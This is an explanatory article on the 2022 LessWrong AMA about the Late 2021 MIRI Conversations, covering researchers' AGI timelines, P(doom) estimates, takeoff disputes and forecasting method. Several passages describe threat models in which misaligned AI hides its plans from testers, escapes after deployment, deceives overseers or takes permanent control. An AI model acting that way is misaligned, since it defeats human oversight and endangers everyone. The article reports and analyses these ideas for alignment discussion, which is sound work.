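# The 2022 MIRI Conversations AMA: what participants said about AI timelines and the probability of doom

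## What was the thread, and what had its participants already said?

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are a series of chat logs in which about a dozen researchers argue over how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence will be and how suddenly it will arrive. On 28 February 2022 Rob Bensinger, who edited the logs, opened an "ask me anything" (AMA) thread on the internet forum LessWrong, where readers could question five of those researchers. Some readers asked for forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive and how likely it was to end in disaster. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

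MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. It works on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, and by 2021 its leaders mostly expected humanity to fail at it. Other researchers in the small field thought the odds were much better. MIRI set up a server on the chat application Discord to discuss the disagreement, and the discussions ran from early September to late November 2021. Yudkowsky argued with Richard Ngo about why alignment is hard and with Paul Christiano about the pace of AI progress. In the last log, he talked with Rohin Shah. MIRI published the logs between November 2021 and February 2022 and left them "deliberately highly unedited and raw". A reader in the closing thread, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, put the total at 198,846 words and asked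 whether anyone planned to summarise them.

MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced on 1 March that questions were open and that answers would come that Wednesday, 2 March. Bensinger wrote in the opening post that Wednesday was only the most likely time and that answers could also come on other days. The thread grew to 199 comments, many of them about how to reason about the future rather than what to expect from it.

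The five people it invited, with their employers at the time, were:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky, of MIRI
- Nate Soares, of MIRI, then its executive director
- Paul Christiano, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano had founded the year before
- Richard Ngo, of OpenAI
- Rohin Shah, of DeepMind

All five spoke for themselves, not for their employers. The logs also include other people. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the Effective Altruism Forum's index to the series, lists Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also took part.

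### Timelines, takeoff and P(doom)

In this field, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AGI (or some other stated level of AI) will arrive. A single year is only one point on that distribution, often the median, but it may also be the year by which the person sees a 10% chance of its arrival.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People disagree about how long it will last and how smooth it will be. These are separate questions, because a takeoff could last only two years and have no sudden jumps.

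P(doom) is the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, which usually means human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as AI systems taking permanent control of the future while people live on. The term has no fixed definition. One person's estimate may cover only extinction, another's may stop at a certain year, and a third person may assume that AGI gets built. This last assumption can change an estimate a lot, as it does in Soares's estimates from 2021.

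### Soares: 77% by 2070

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, finished a report that put the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. Soares thought this far too low. In Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), which date from September of that year, Soares took a short version of Carlsmith's argument and put new odds on each of its three steps:

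1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make plans, and understand what power over people would do for those plans: 85%.
2. Given that, it is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy: 95%.
3. Given both, the misaligned systems that people deploy disempower humanity on the scale of an existential catastrophe: 95%.

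Multiplying the three gives 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 77%, which is the probability of "doom by 2070". Leaving out the first step gives about 90%, the probability of "doom, given AGI by 2070". The two figures are consistent, and they differ only because of the 15% chance that AGI takes longer. The gap could be much larger for someone with late timelines. The 90% shouldn't be applied to AGI that arrives after 2070, since Soares told Carlsmith that humanity's odds would be much better in that case.

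Soares called the numbers "very quick-and-dirty" and thought them, if anything, a bit low. Part of the reason is what he calls the multi-stage fallacy. If someone breaks a claim into *n* steps that must all hold, and tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each, the product tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 12.5% for three steps and about 1.5% for six. Carlsmith's 5% is between those two. Soares then put off-the-cuff odds on the six-step version of the argument and got 69%, where three steps had given 77%, though his underlying beliefs had not changed. Carlsmith replied that some claims really are conjunctive (a lottery win, then a shark attack, then lightning, all by New Year's Day), and that "AI arrives", "alignment is hard" and "we fail" are separate questions on which a reasonable person can be separately unsure. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether 5% is too low, because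 the two also disagreed about nearly every input.

Soares put the chance of advanced AI within about half a century above 80%, mostly because of the state of the field. He argued that fifteen years earlier, sceptics could name things AI could not do, such as recognising images or playing Go, and that AI had since learned to do most of them, leaving "intangibles". He would not have been shocked to learn that some group was on the brink of building such a system, and thought that news might come in 20 years, or 10, or 2. Carlsmith was sympathetic but pointed to brain emulation, where fifty years of good neuroscience may still have covered less than half the distance.

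The two 95% figures depend less on alignment being extremely difficult than readers might expect. Soares expected it to be too hard to finish between the day one team has a sufficiently capable AGI and the day somebody deploys one. Soares also didn't expect a smaller disaster to change anyone's behaviour first. The range of capabilities at which an AI could do a trillion dollars' worth of damage but not kill everyone seemed narrow, and the response to the coronavirus suggested that governments would waste the warning anyway. Carlsmith replied that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were much smaller accidents and still set an industry back.

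These numbers are high even for this group. Eleven other people reviewed Carlsmith's report, and their overall estimates of the probability of doom by 2070 ranged from 0.00002% to 65%.

### Yudkowsky: "incredibly grim", and no figure

Yudkowsky was at least as pessimistic entering the thread, but he had not expressed his view as a percentage. In early September 2021 he answered questions from an invited and mostly anonymous group about what could still be done about AGI. According to MIRI's summary, the situation looked "incredibly grim" to him because the field had made almost no progress on alignment and he had no promising research ideas left.

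The argument behind this is roughly that whoever builds AGI first will have between three months and two years before somebody else builds it too. To survive, the leader must use that time to stop everyone else, an action Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act. Any AI strong enough to do this is also strong enough to be lethal if misaligned, and nobody will know how to align it in time. Better coordination between a few companies would not be enough, because the technology would still spread to less careful groups. Success would take what Yudkowsky calls a "miracle", meaning that this picture turns out to be wrong in some way that helps.

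Yudkowsky said only that the timelines in question were not "very long", and had reasons for declining to be more exact. Soares came closest to giving a numerical timeline. MIRI recommends his comments on Carlsmith as a good distillation of its leadership's qualitative views on timelines and catastrophe, but the 85% and the 77% are Soares's own figures, and there is no evidence that Yudkowsky would have endorsed them.

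### Shah: about 10%, on a narrow definition

Shah's figures are older and come from AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview of 6 August 2019, when Shah was still a doctoral student at Berkeley. Shah put the chance of AGI within two decades, by about 2039, at very roughly 50%. Shah also guessed there was about a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those who worry about the long-term future did nothing more to prevent it.

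Summarizing this as "P(doom) = 10%" omits most of the conditions. The figure covers only extinction caused by AI systems that pursue their own goals against ours. It excludes misuse, as well as a slower route Shah considered quite possible, in which people gradually hand the economy over to AI systems and end up with no say in it. It also assumes no further help from the people most worried about the problem, though such help should lower the risk. The figure is Shah's view before adjusting for what other researchers think. Shah first answered "80 to 90%", then worried that 90% was overconfident.

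Shah was optimistic for several reasons. He thought AI would probably improve gradually, so that systems would fail in small ways before they could fail in fatal ones, and researchers would fix the underlying fault instead of hiding it. More capable systems might also become easier to understand, because they would rely more on concepts that people use. Soares instead pictured researchers retraining a system until its plans to kill everyone no longer showed up in their tests. Much of the difference between 10% and 77% depends on which of these two accounts of AI developers one finds believable.

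### Christiano, Ngo and the takeoff dispute

MIRI's summaries of the logs don't include a year for AGI or a probability of catastrophe from either Christiano or Ngo. Ngo appears in them as a moderate optimist who expected narrow AI to become superhuman at many kinds of scientific research and saw promise in training systems on bounded tasks with human feedback. Ngo also doubted that Yudkowsky's abstract account of goal-seeking could predict much about real systems. Christiano appears mainly as one side of the argument over takeoff, which takes up much of the series.

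Christiano had set out the position in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds", where he predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas growth of around 3% a year doubles output in a little under 25 years. Christiano's takeoff is therefore slow only compared with Yudkowsky's view. The order of events matters because, on Christiano's view, the economy would become visibly strange before AI became overwhelmingly powerful, which would give governments and companies time to react.

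The main argument is that before anyone builds an extraordinarily capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. That AI will already be worth a great deal of money, so people will use it, and competitors will work hard on improvements until few large, easy ones remain. By 2021 Christiano thought the basic technology already existed in systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and that decades of added computing power would increase its impact steadily and fairly predictably.

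Yudkowsky held that nobody yet knew how to build AGI or how far off it was. He expected that once someone did find out how to build it, the system would go very quickly from unremarkable to able to save or destroy the world, perhaps with little economic effect beforehand. The standard example of such a threshold is human evolution. Modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species that builds reactors, while chimpanzees have no industry at all. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for engineering ability, whereas AI companies are trying to produce useful AI at every step.

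Soares argued Yudkowsky's side in similar terms, saying that a nanomachine design that is 90% right does not have 90% of the effect, and that a million hours of work by six-year-olds cannot replace 100,000 hours by trained software engineers. Carlsmith objected that aeroplanes had also crossed a line between not flying and flying, yet the first powered ones, in 1903, flew only a few hundred feet, and it took years before aeroplanes could cross an ocean. Carlsmith found the comparison between six-year-olds and engineers more persuasive, and thought it plausible that a single tenfold increase in a model's size could close a gap of that kind.

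Recent results left the disagreement unsettled. Yudkowsky conceded that GPT-3 was some evidence for a view close to Christiano's, had been unpleasantly surprised by how little design work it took to get systems that generalise, and now found it more plausible that AI might stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence. But Yudkowsky also considered EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play, close to a refutation of Christiano's view that progress follows smooth trends. The two did agree on a bet about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

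Shah and Soares differed on how much takeoff speed matters to P(doom). Shah told AI Impacts that if AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, the chance of doom would be something like 70%, "maybe more", though Shah trusted that number even less than the others. Soares granted that AI's own contributions to research might determine whether the final stretch lasts three months or three years, but thought this mattered much less than how well prepared people are when it begins.

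## What figures did participants give in the thread?

Rohin Shah was the only one of the five invited researchers to give both a date for AGI and a probability of doom. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a reader asked for the year with a 10% chance of AGI and the probability of doom given AGI in that year. Shah answered "2030, 20%" without explanation. Christiano gave figures for what would follow if alignment failed, but not for how likely it was to fail. Yudkowsky, Soares and Ngo gave neither a year nor a probability.

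### Shah's 2030 and 20%

Shah saw a 10% chance of AGI by 2030. The question could also mean a 10% chance in that year alone, but that reading is unlikely. When another reader asked for his "10% timelines", Shah answered "maybe 2030 for x-risky systems", meaning systems that could cause an existential catastrophe. Such a system might not be AGI, since an AI might be that dangerous without matching people at most intellectual work. But Shah gave the same year for both, so he probably wasn't distinguishing sharply between them.

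Another of Shah's answers gives a rough idea of his median. Matthew Barnett, a commenter, asked how researchers would change their work if they learned that transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) would take half as long as they expected. Shah replied that he often acted on his 10% date, so learning that AI would arrive exactly halfway between then and his median could affect him the same way as longer timelines. This is true only if the halfway point is later than his 10% date. Counting from 2022, with 2030 as the 10% date, his median would have to be later than 2038. This is an inference from an offhand remark, and it treats AGI and transformative AI as the same thing, but it's compatible with Shah's 2019 guess of about 50% by 2039.

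A third answer, from Shah, includes a much wider range. Ben Pace asked how long the participants would take to write the textbook on how to build AGI if nobody ever died. Shah worked backwards from "timelines of 10^1 - 10^2 years" (10 to 100 years, or about 2032 to 2122). He rounded the range to powers of ten and used it only to make a guess about the textbook, so it adds little to the 2030 figure. Shah also thought AGI would probably come from something recognisably like current machine learning. He gave a low probability to a new approach as different from machine learning as machine learning is from expert systems, older programs that follow hand-written rules.

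Shah gave a 10% probability that AGI arrives by 2030 and a 20% probability of doom if it arrives in 2030. The probability that AGI arrives by 2030 and leads to doom is the product of these, 2%, only if the risk of doom also averages 20% for AGI that arrives earlier, such as in 2024 or 2027. If doom were twice as likely for AGI that arrives in those earlier years, the answer would be closer to 4%.

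Shah's 2% leaves out the 90% of his distribution after 2030, so it isn't his overall P(doom). If AGI is certain to arrive eventually and carries a 10% risk after 2030, the total is 2% plus 0.9 × 10%, or 11%. With a 5% risk after 2030, the total is 6.5%, and with a constant 20% risk, it is 20%. Shah didn't say which of these he believed. If more time to prepare makes AGI safer, which seems likely, his overall figure was below 20%.

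Shah's 20% isn't directly comparable to his 2019 estimate of about 10%. The 2019 estimate was for extinction alone, whenever AGI arrived. The 20% assumes AGI arrives early and is for "doom", which neither Shah nor the reader who asked the question defined.

### What Shah's estimate depended on

Shah explained what would raise or lower his P(doom). In his rough model, an AI does what its overseers intended if their oversight during training is strong enough, but how strong it has to be is unknown. P(doom) then mostly depends on whether the people who train powerful systems have oversight that strong. Better technical methods are the main way to get it, though competent institutions also help.

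To show why oversight matters so much, Shah imagined overseers who know everything the AI knows, and said he could then no longer tell a good story that ends in disaster. The commenter Vaniver objected that even with perfect oversight, people would still have to decide what they want, coordinate with each other, and build the safe system at a competitive cost. Shah agreed that a good future needs more than oversight. He meant only that such oversight would deal with the technical problem, and was arguing against people who think a clever enough AI can beat any oversight process. The thought experiment doesn't justify a low P(doom) by itself, since nobody expects oversight that good.

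Shah was fairly hopeful about institutions. He was more than 95% confident that the large technology companies would recognise AI as potentially world-ending and have at least some process for handling it. This is a low bar, and the questioner soon asked whether such processes would be sufficient. Shah expected government regulation to reduce existential risk on balance, mostly because even badly designed rules would be unlikely to speed companies up. He thought a military race to AGI would probably reverse this, but he called that view very unstable.

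In Shah's usual story of success, researchers find a way to align powerful AI that takes few resources compared with building it, everyone uses the method, and governments catch the few who don't. Shah expected Yudkowsky to reply that such a method is magical and won't arrive before everyone dies. He thought this was the real disagreement between them. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, suggested that they also disagreed about whether many well-behaved AIs could defend the world against a single misaligned AI built by accident in a secret military laboratory. Shah agreed that this mattered, but thought it mattered less than the difficulty of aligning very capable systems.

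About a month after the AMA, a reader asked Shah how likely it was that an AI catastrophe, if one happened, would come only after the systems involved had been deployed. Shah answered "Idk, 95%?" and added that he should probably go a bit lower because he hadn't thought hard about it. The figure assumes a catastrophe happens and doesn't estimate how likely one is. Shah considered a system deployed when people were running it mainly to get useful output, rather than to see how it behaves and improve it.

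He had two reasons for expecting misaligned AI to strike after deployment. First, developers probably watch a system less closely once it is in use, so it can escape from deployment before it is capable enough to escape from training. Second, more than 99% of its inputs come after deployment, so an AI waiting for a good opportunity will most likely find one then.

One commenter expected early research AI to destroy the world long before anyone had put AGI to commercial use. This can be consistent with Shah's view, because a laboratory that uses an unreleased AI for research has deployed it in Shah's sense, even if no customer has used it. The two views conflict if an AI becomes lethal while developers are still training it, which is easier to imagine for someone who expects capabilities to jump suddenly.

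### If alignment fails

Christiano gave his figures in answer to a different question. A reader asked what happens when alignment methods that worked on weaker systems stop working on stronger ones, and suggested three outcomes. The AI might end up with no human values and fill the galaxies with paperclips. It might end up with some and fill the galaxies with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce happiness. Or it might end up with enough that recognisable humans survive, though something has still gone wrong.

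Christiano thought that alignment methods typically fail once the AI can outsmart or overpower its overseers. Training mostly constrains what the AI does until then, but very little does afterwards. He therefore doubted that near misses such as hedonium were likely, and thought the most likely result was a universe "orthogonal to anything we directly care about", perhaps less like us than aliens would be.

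He then made two estimates:

- He put the chance that the result is acceptable anyway at under 50%. The thought here is that humans could have been in the AI's position, and that a decent member of the cosmos might not mind too much who gets to use it. The number depends partly on what the AI's psychology turns out to be like and partly on hard questions in moral philosophy.
- He put the chance that the AI cares enough about humans to leave them a tiny share of the universe at "maybe also ~50%". His example of a tiny share was 10⁻³⁰. An AI might do this as part of a trade with other civilisations, or just because such a small gift requires hardly any concern for humans.

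A 10⁻³⁰ share of the ordinary matter in the observable universe has very roughly twice the mass of the Moon, which is plenty for a human civilisation to live on.

These estimates are the clearest sign in the thread that AI takeover (AI systems taking permanent control) and extinction are separate events. If takeover had a 20% chance and half of takeovers left humans a small share, the chance of a takeover that left humans nothing would be 10%. Someone who counts every takeover as doom would report 20%, while someone who counts only extinction would report a figure nearer 10%, even if they agreed on how likely each outcome was.

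The 20% in that example is illustrative, as Christiano gave no probability of takeover in the thread. His first estimate isn't a probability of survival, because on the view he describes, an outcome could be acceptable even if every human were dead. The second estimate is compatible with a great many deaths along the way, and he warned that conflict between aggressive civilisations might lead to "horrifying outcomes for us".

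One participant, probably Shah, mostly agreed with Christiano and gave a probability for each of the reader's three outcomes. Shah was one of the three people the reader most wanted to hear from.

| Outcome, given that alignment fails to scale | Probability |
|---|---|
| None of the intended values carry over | 65% |
| Some carry over | 5% |
| Many carry over, but something goes wrong | 30% |

The three probabilities are all conditional on alignment having failed, so they add up to 100% and the 65% is not a P(doom). The author had barely thought about the question and expected the numbers to change a lot with more information. The author had no particular scenario in mind for the 5%, which was only an allowance for being wrong about how all this works.

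The 30% also covers more than the reader's third outcome. It includes futures in which people upload their minds to computers, enhance them and discard much of what evolution gave them, but never leave Earth because AI has taken everything else. Even if nobody died, someone who defines existential catastrophe as losing most of humanity's potential would call this doom.

The reader had also asked how the outcomes would be distributed across all the civilisations that fail at alignment. The author replied that civilisations very similar to ours would nearly all end up with the same one of the three outcomes. The 65% for the first outcome and 30% for the third therefore measure the author's uncertainty about which one that is, not the share of such civilisations that would reach each outcome.

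### Takeoff

Nobody in the thread estimated how long takeoff would last. Shah came closest when Barnett asked what researchers would do differently if the world economy's fastest annual growth turned out to be 25% instead of 50%. Shah answered that a 25% peak would mean no singularity had happened, and that at that rate it might take decades or even centuries to develop all physically possible technology. He thought this could happen if humanity moved very cautiously, but he didn't particularly expect it.

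An economy growing at 25% a year doubles in a little over three years. That is fast enough for the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, but at that rate the economy would never reach the one-year doubling that follows it in the definition. Shah evidently expected growth to go far beyond 25%. He treated a doubling of the economy's growth rate as an early sign of takeoff. He expected most of his own predictions about the AI field to fail from around that point, because the world would by then have changed in ways he hadn't foreseen.

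Shah said the peak growth rate in a singularity made no difference to his plans, since everything that matters for safety would happen well before the peak. Barnett thought a slower takeoff would bring more oversight because people would have longer to adjust. Shah thought that if growth did stay so low, humanity must be coordinating to hold back despite the great deal of money available. He would then try to work out how humanity was coordinating and use the same techniques to get far more oversight of AI systems.

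Timelines mattered more to his plans than growth rates did. If his timelines were half as long, he would change little. Influence over the companies building AGI would become more valuable, but as a DeepMind employee he was already well placed to have it. If his timelines were twice as long, he might turn to "weirder alignment theory", perhaps at Christiano's Alignment Research Center. He would also lean that way if society were more cautious about AI than he thought, because finding the right solution would then matter more than having influence.

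### Yudkowsky, Soares and Ngo

Yudkowsky gave no numerical forecast in the thread, but his answers were as bleak as his earlier statements. A reader who had just finished a mathematics degree and was starting a doctorate in computer science asked him for advice on entering alignment research at what Yudkowsky would see as a very late stage. Yudkowsky had none to give and wrote, "It's not clear to me what makes a difference at this point." A second reader asked whether he had advice for at least the 10% of possible worlds in which humanity wasn't doomed, and got no answer.

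Christiano was much more hopeful when somebody asked what share of people could do useful alignment work. He thought the field was struggling to grow because researchers didn't yet know what they should be trying to do, but he expected it to take on many more people reasonably soon.

Yudkowsky came closest to ruling out survival in an answer about coherent extrapolated volition, his old proposal for an AI that would do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Someone asked whether the proposal was meant to look fair to everyone, so that rival projects would have less reason to race. Yudkowsky said yes, and that such promises would be nice "if there were any possibility of surviving the first AGI built". It's safer to read this as a statement of how hopeless he felt than as a literal probability of zero, because he had elsewhere left room for a "miracle".

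One reader hoped that part of the alignment problem could be written as a theorem, which a narrow and therefore safe AI could then prove. Yudkowsky replied that if people could state a theorem whose proof would save the world, they would be "a great deal closer to survival than we are in reality". Soares said that a theorem might guarantee that a system picks good actions once it has a correct description of which actions lead to good results, but that most of the work is in producing that description. He thought anyone who could write it down would have nearly solved alignment, and he expected somebody else to end the world first.

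Another reader, Karl von Wendt, asked Yudkowsky whether he would destroy the world if he were superintelligent. Yudkowsky said he would, from the point of view of natural selection. Evolution had selected his ancestors for spreading their genes, but he would use his power for other things, such as giving nice things to his fellow humans. He expected an AI to disregard its developers' goals in the same way and pursue whatever odd desires training had happened to leave in it. Von Wendt saw some hope in this, because it shows that a brain can contain a wish to treat others well. That is true, but it doesn't explain how to put the same wish into a machine.

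Soares made the most direct comparison of risks. Asked whether AGI was more dangerous than threats such as engineered pandemics, he wrote "For sure". He argued that it is hard to kill literally everyone without trying to, so nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics looked to him like global catastrophes at most. He said a virus designed to wipe out humanity might be easier to make than AGI, but nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on making one. AI, by contrast, would in his view kill people "by default" if humanity carried on as it was.

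The person who had asked wasn't convinced, and argued that an AGI told to make a steel factory profitable might seize a mine or enslave a country, but that killing everyone would take a lot of effort, put the AGI at risk, and leave nobody to buy the steel. Other commenters answered that developers don't know how to give an AI a goal as specific as running a steel business, and that an AI much smarter than people could kill them with little effort. Soares's "by default" depends on both claims. If either is wrong, AGI could still be a very serious danger, but extinction would no longer be the expected result.

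Soares also asked Ngo, Christiano and Shah for a detailed story in which things go well. Only Shah replied, with a document from a couple of years earlier. He admitted that it mostly covered the period before any AI could kill everyone. A reader pointed out that tools for inspecting an AI might reveal that it was planning to kill people without providing a way to fix it. Shah agreed that the document didn't address this.

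Ngo gave no timeline and no view on the odds of catastrophe. The closest he came to a forecast was when he described Pace's imaginary textbook. He said machine learning would have a key role in it, but most of what researchers knew in 2022 would be in the applied chapters. The theory chapters would explain how neural networks, or whatever replaced them, work on the inside. Ngo evidently expected researchers to understand these systems much better one day, but he didn't say whether that would happen before or after AGI.

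### Numbers that are not forecasts

Several other figures in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* look like estimates of timelines or doom when read out of context. Shah's "10% chance of extinction" is the easiest to misread. Barnett had asked what would change if misalignment were half as costly as researchers thought, and Shah wanted to know what "half" meant. He assumed, "for purposes of argument", a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of moderate costs, then listed five ways of making this less bad. A fall from 10% to 5% wouldn't change his work, but a fall to zero would make him leave alignment.

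Some smaller ones:

- Christiano guessed 10,000 to 100 million years, and Shah about 100,000. These are answers to Pace's textbook question, and they refer to one immortal person doing the work alone. In Christiano's case, that person has a single cluster of 2022 computers.
- Soares mentioned five years and 15 years. He was describing how long things might take for researchers who had a serious plan to save the world by proving a theorem, and his point was that he knew of no such people.
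- The year 2041 comes from a commenter's table of contents for the imaginary textbook, whose preface mentions "the infamous incident of 2041". The commenter labelled the whole thing "unbridled speculation".
- A reader wrote that nearly everyone in the debates seemed to put the chance of "if we scale we all die" above 5%. This was the reader's impression, and the participants had not agreed on any such figure.

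The closest thing to a P(doom) for Yudkowsky is a guess by Vaniver, who compared AGI with nuclear weapons and tried to imagine how surprised Yudkowsky would be if each turned out all right. Vaniver guessed that Yudkowsky would give nuclear weapons, as seen from the 1930s, a 3–30% chance of a good outcome, and AGI, as seen from the 2020s, a 0.03–3% chance. The AGI range would mean a P(doom) of 97% to 99.97%, which fits Yudkowsky's tone. But the ends of the 0.03–3% range differ by a factor of 100, and Vaniver put a question mark after it. Vaniver also said it would be nice to hear Yudkowsky's own answer, but Yudkowsky didn't give one.

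## Why did participants put little weight on a single number?

A commenter called Signer thought that nearly everyone in the debates put the probability of doom above 5%, and asked what the debates were for. Signer argued that if 5% is already enough reason to work on global coordination, it hardly matters whether the true figure is 10% or 90%. Shah answered in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* that P(doom) is useful to people who compare causes, such as grant-makers at Open Philanthropy. He said it was "not all that important" to him, and changing his mind about it wasn't one of his goals.

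Shah wanted to learn the models behind the numbers. He said that people who disagree widely about P(doom) usually have very different models of how AI works, and that those models have different implications for which research can succeed. Yudkowsky's model, as Shah understood it, implies that Shah's research is useless. Shah thought that gaining a new model he actually believed would probably matter more than a full year of his other work. He hadn't particularly expected the debates to give him one, and he couldn't easily point to anything he had changed his mind about, but he was confident that he could state Yudkowsky's view much better than before.

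Bensinger agreed with Shah and called caring about AI risk at all "a pretty small (albeit indispensable) step", because so many decisions depend on other questions. These include whether researchers should keep some of their ideas secret, whether a smaller disaster will come first and whether the warning would help, and whether a start-up or a government will build AGI. Two people with the same P(doom) can disagree about all of these.

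Signer replied that the indispensable steps should come first, by which Signer meant that developers should stop scaling up any system with a 5% chance of catastrophe. Signer thought that spreading a moderately pessimistic view might do more to bring this about than getting experts to agree. This is a fair point about a rule that needs only a threshold, but developers would still have to agree on which systems carry a 5% risk, and for that they need a model of the risk.

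### The same number for different reasons

Shah's model of oversight shows how much a single figure can hide. If R is the strength of oversight that a powerful AI requires and S is the strength that developers achieve, the model is roughly:

P(doom) = P(S < R)

Two people could both put P(doom) at 20%, one because they think alignment is fairly easy but developers are careless, and the other because they think alignment is hard but developers are careful. News that a government had made strict testing compulsory would reassure the first person a good deal and the second much less. Shah said his opinions about how sensibly society behaves would shift his P(doom) by "some amount", but he thought disagreements about the mechanisms of intelligence were far more important.

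It's also unclear what "strong" oversight includes. Vaniver tried to describe how doom could happen even with Shah's imagined overseers, who know everything the AI knows. In one story, the overseers ask whether a plan will cure cancer, find that it will, and approve it without asking whether it leaves humanity able to build other AIs later. In another, they discover that a plan is terrible, but a group that considers it good enough steals the code before the overseers can fix it.

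Shah had meant to leave theft out of the thought experiment. About the cancer plan, he asked whether the AI had made the information convincing on purpose and, if so, why nobody had noticed. Vaniver answered that the AI needn't deceive anyone. Programmers fix the bugs that visibly stop a program from working but miss the ones they never thought to test for. Shah then suggested dropping the point. But if good oversight includes thinking of the right questions, the required strength R is higher than "knowing everything the AI knows" suggests.

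### One story or many

The longest argument in the thread was about how to picture the future. Ngo had ended his part of the debates by suggesting that people stop arguing with Yudkowsky's worldview and try to "inhabit it deeply enough to rederive his conclusions". Vaniver took up this suggestion in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. Yudkowsky's statements seemed to him to come from one connected picture of the world, whereas other people often said things that were merely "not absurd". He wanted more people to talk about their mainline, the detailed scenario a forecaster treats as the leading one.

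Shah didn't see why anyone would want to have a mainline, which he understood as being so confident about one future that you could give an answer more than 50% probability on each of several very different questions about it. He thought that made sense for predicting whether the pavement will be wet after rain, but not for something as uncertain as the future of AI. An ideal reasoner would keep a list of hypotheses and update their weights, and Shah thought that keeping only one would give bad results. When he says that something may happen, he means it happens in a non-trivial share of the futures he considers possible.

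Christiano also thinks in distributions. He said he does something like drawing random samples of the future, and draws new ones if he notices an inconsistency. He thought neat stories that explain everything usually work badly, often even when written in hindsight.

Soares replied that nobody was objecting to having many scenarios, but that people describe futures by their properties and lose track of which properties can go together. For example, showing that 14 is even and that 7 is odd doesn't show that a number can be both. Soares suggested giving at least one concrete example that has all the properties at once, and had seen almost nobody visibly try this for hopeful AGI scenarios.

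John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, compared this to a check he makes when building a mathematical model. Before proving anything from a list of conditions, he looks for one system that satisfies them all, which shows that the conditions are consistent. A mainline can show consistency in the same way, even if it is unlikely. For example, a story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has only about an 11% chance of being entirely right, but it is still more likely than any other combination of those details.

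Much of the disagreement disappeared under this definition. Shah agreed that the check is very useful, and said that whenever he discussed whole worlds with Yudkowsky, he was describing one of his ten leading scenarios. Vaniver said that by a mainline he meant only the scenario with the most weight, which needn't be above 50%. He compared it to a start-up's business plan, which helps the founders even if they see almost no chance of following it exactly. He didn't think people should always have a mainline, only that it was worth having one about AGI. One commenter added that someone who sees ten very different futures, each at about 10%, would have to choose a mainline more or less arbitrarily.

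Christiano suggested that the rest of the disagreement is so hard to resolve because Yudkowsky believes in strong regularities that should hold across all plausible futures. If a hopeful scenario breaks one of them, Yudkowsky considers that feature very improbable, while the person who proposed the scenario thinks it is unlikely only in the way that every detailed scenario is. Asking both of them for a mainline scenario doesn't help, because each can correctly call the other's improbable.

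### Does being concrete make people more pessimistic?

In the last of the debates, Yudkowsky told Shah that any consistent story about how an AI works inside will give a less optimistic forecast than freely combining desirable features. His example was an AI that "just helps humans". When asked how powerful it is, its supporters can imagine it handing over complete instructions for building nanotechnology, but when asked how safe it is, they can imagine a different AI that gives a mathematician a hint about a proof.

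Vaniver recognised the mistake from his own experience. He had once refused to believe Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no voting rule based on ranked preferences can meet a short list of reasonable conditions when there are three or more options. He changed his mind when he had to write out a whole voting rule and couldn't. He thought that leaving even one extra thing unspecified could let someone believe the chance of doom is 5% when it is really 100%.

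Shah agreed with the abstract principle but thought it proved very little. He argued that freely combining the most optimistic features would give a P(doom) of about 0%, so the principle shows only that the risk is at least about zero, not that doom is nearly inevitable. His own estimate was already far above zero. He also denied that he was freely combining features, since he was trying to predict what an AI would be like from what its training selects for. Vaniver accepted that this is more specific but thought it could still leave Shah with too much freedom.

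Another commenter asked how it could ever be right to become more pessimistic before seeing the details. In probability theory, today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates one expects to hold later, so someone who can foresee that the details will raise their P(doom) should raise it now. One reply gave the example of a person who might vaguely expect one of their siblings to take out the rubbish today, even though Alice is staying with a friend, Bob never does it and Carol is busy with a class project. The commenter answered that people's difficulty is then with narrowing down the options, not with the update. That seems right, and the participants disagreed about how to narrow down the options for AGI.

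### Working the examples

Shah and Vaniver then tried to work out which way the error goes. Nobody can imagine a future in full, so forecasters estimate the probability of separate features and often multiply them as if they were independent. Vaniver gave an example from whole numbers in which this is too optimistic, and Shah gave one in which it is too pessimistic:

| Features of a random whole number | Estimate from multiplying | True share |
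|---|---|---|
| Even, and odd | 50% × 50% = 25% | 0% |
| Even, and divisible by 4 | 50% × 25% = 12.5% | 25% |

In general, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(A, B). The covariance is negative if the features tend to exclude each other and positive if they tend to occur together, so simply multiplying the two probabilities can give a result that is too high or too low.

Vaniver objected that the two directions aren't equivalent, because adding a condition can never create new solutions. At best, the condition is superfluous, as "even" is for a number divisible by 4. This is true, but it doesn't show that multiplying is too optimistic on average. If two features each have a probability of 10%, multiplying gives 1%, while the true probability of having both can be anywhere from 0% to 10%, so the estimate can be at most one percentage point too high but up to nine too low.

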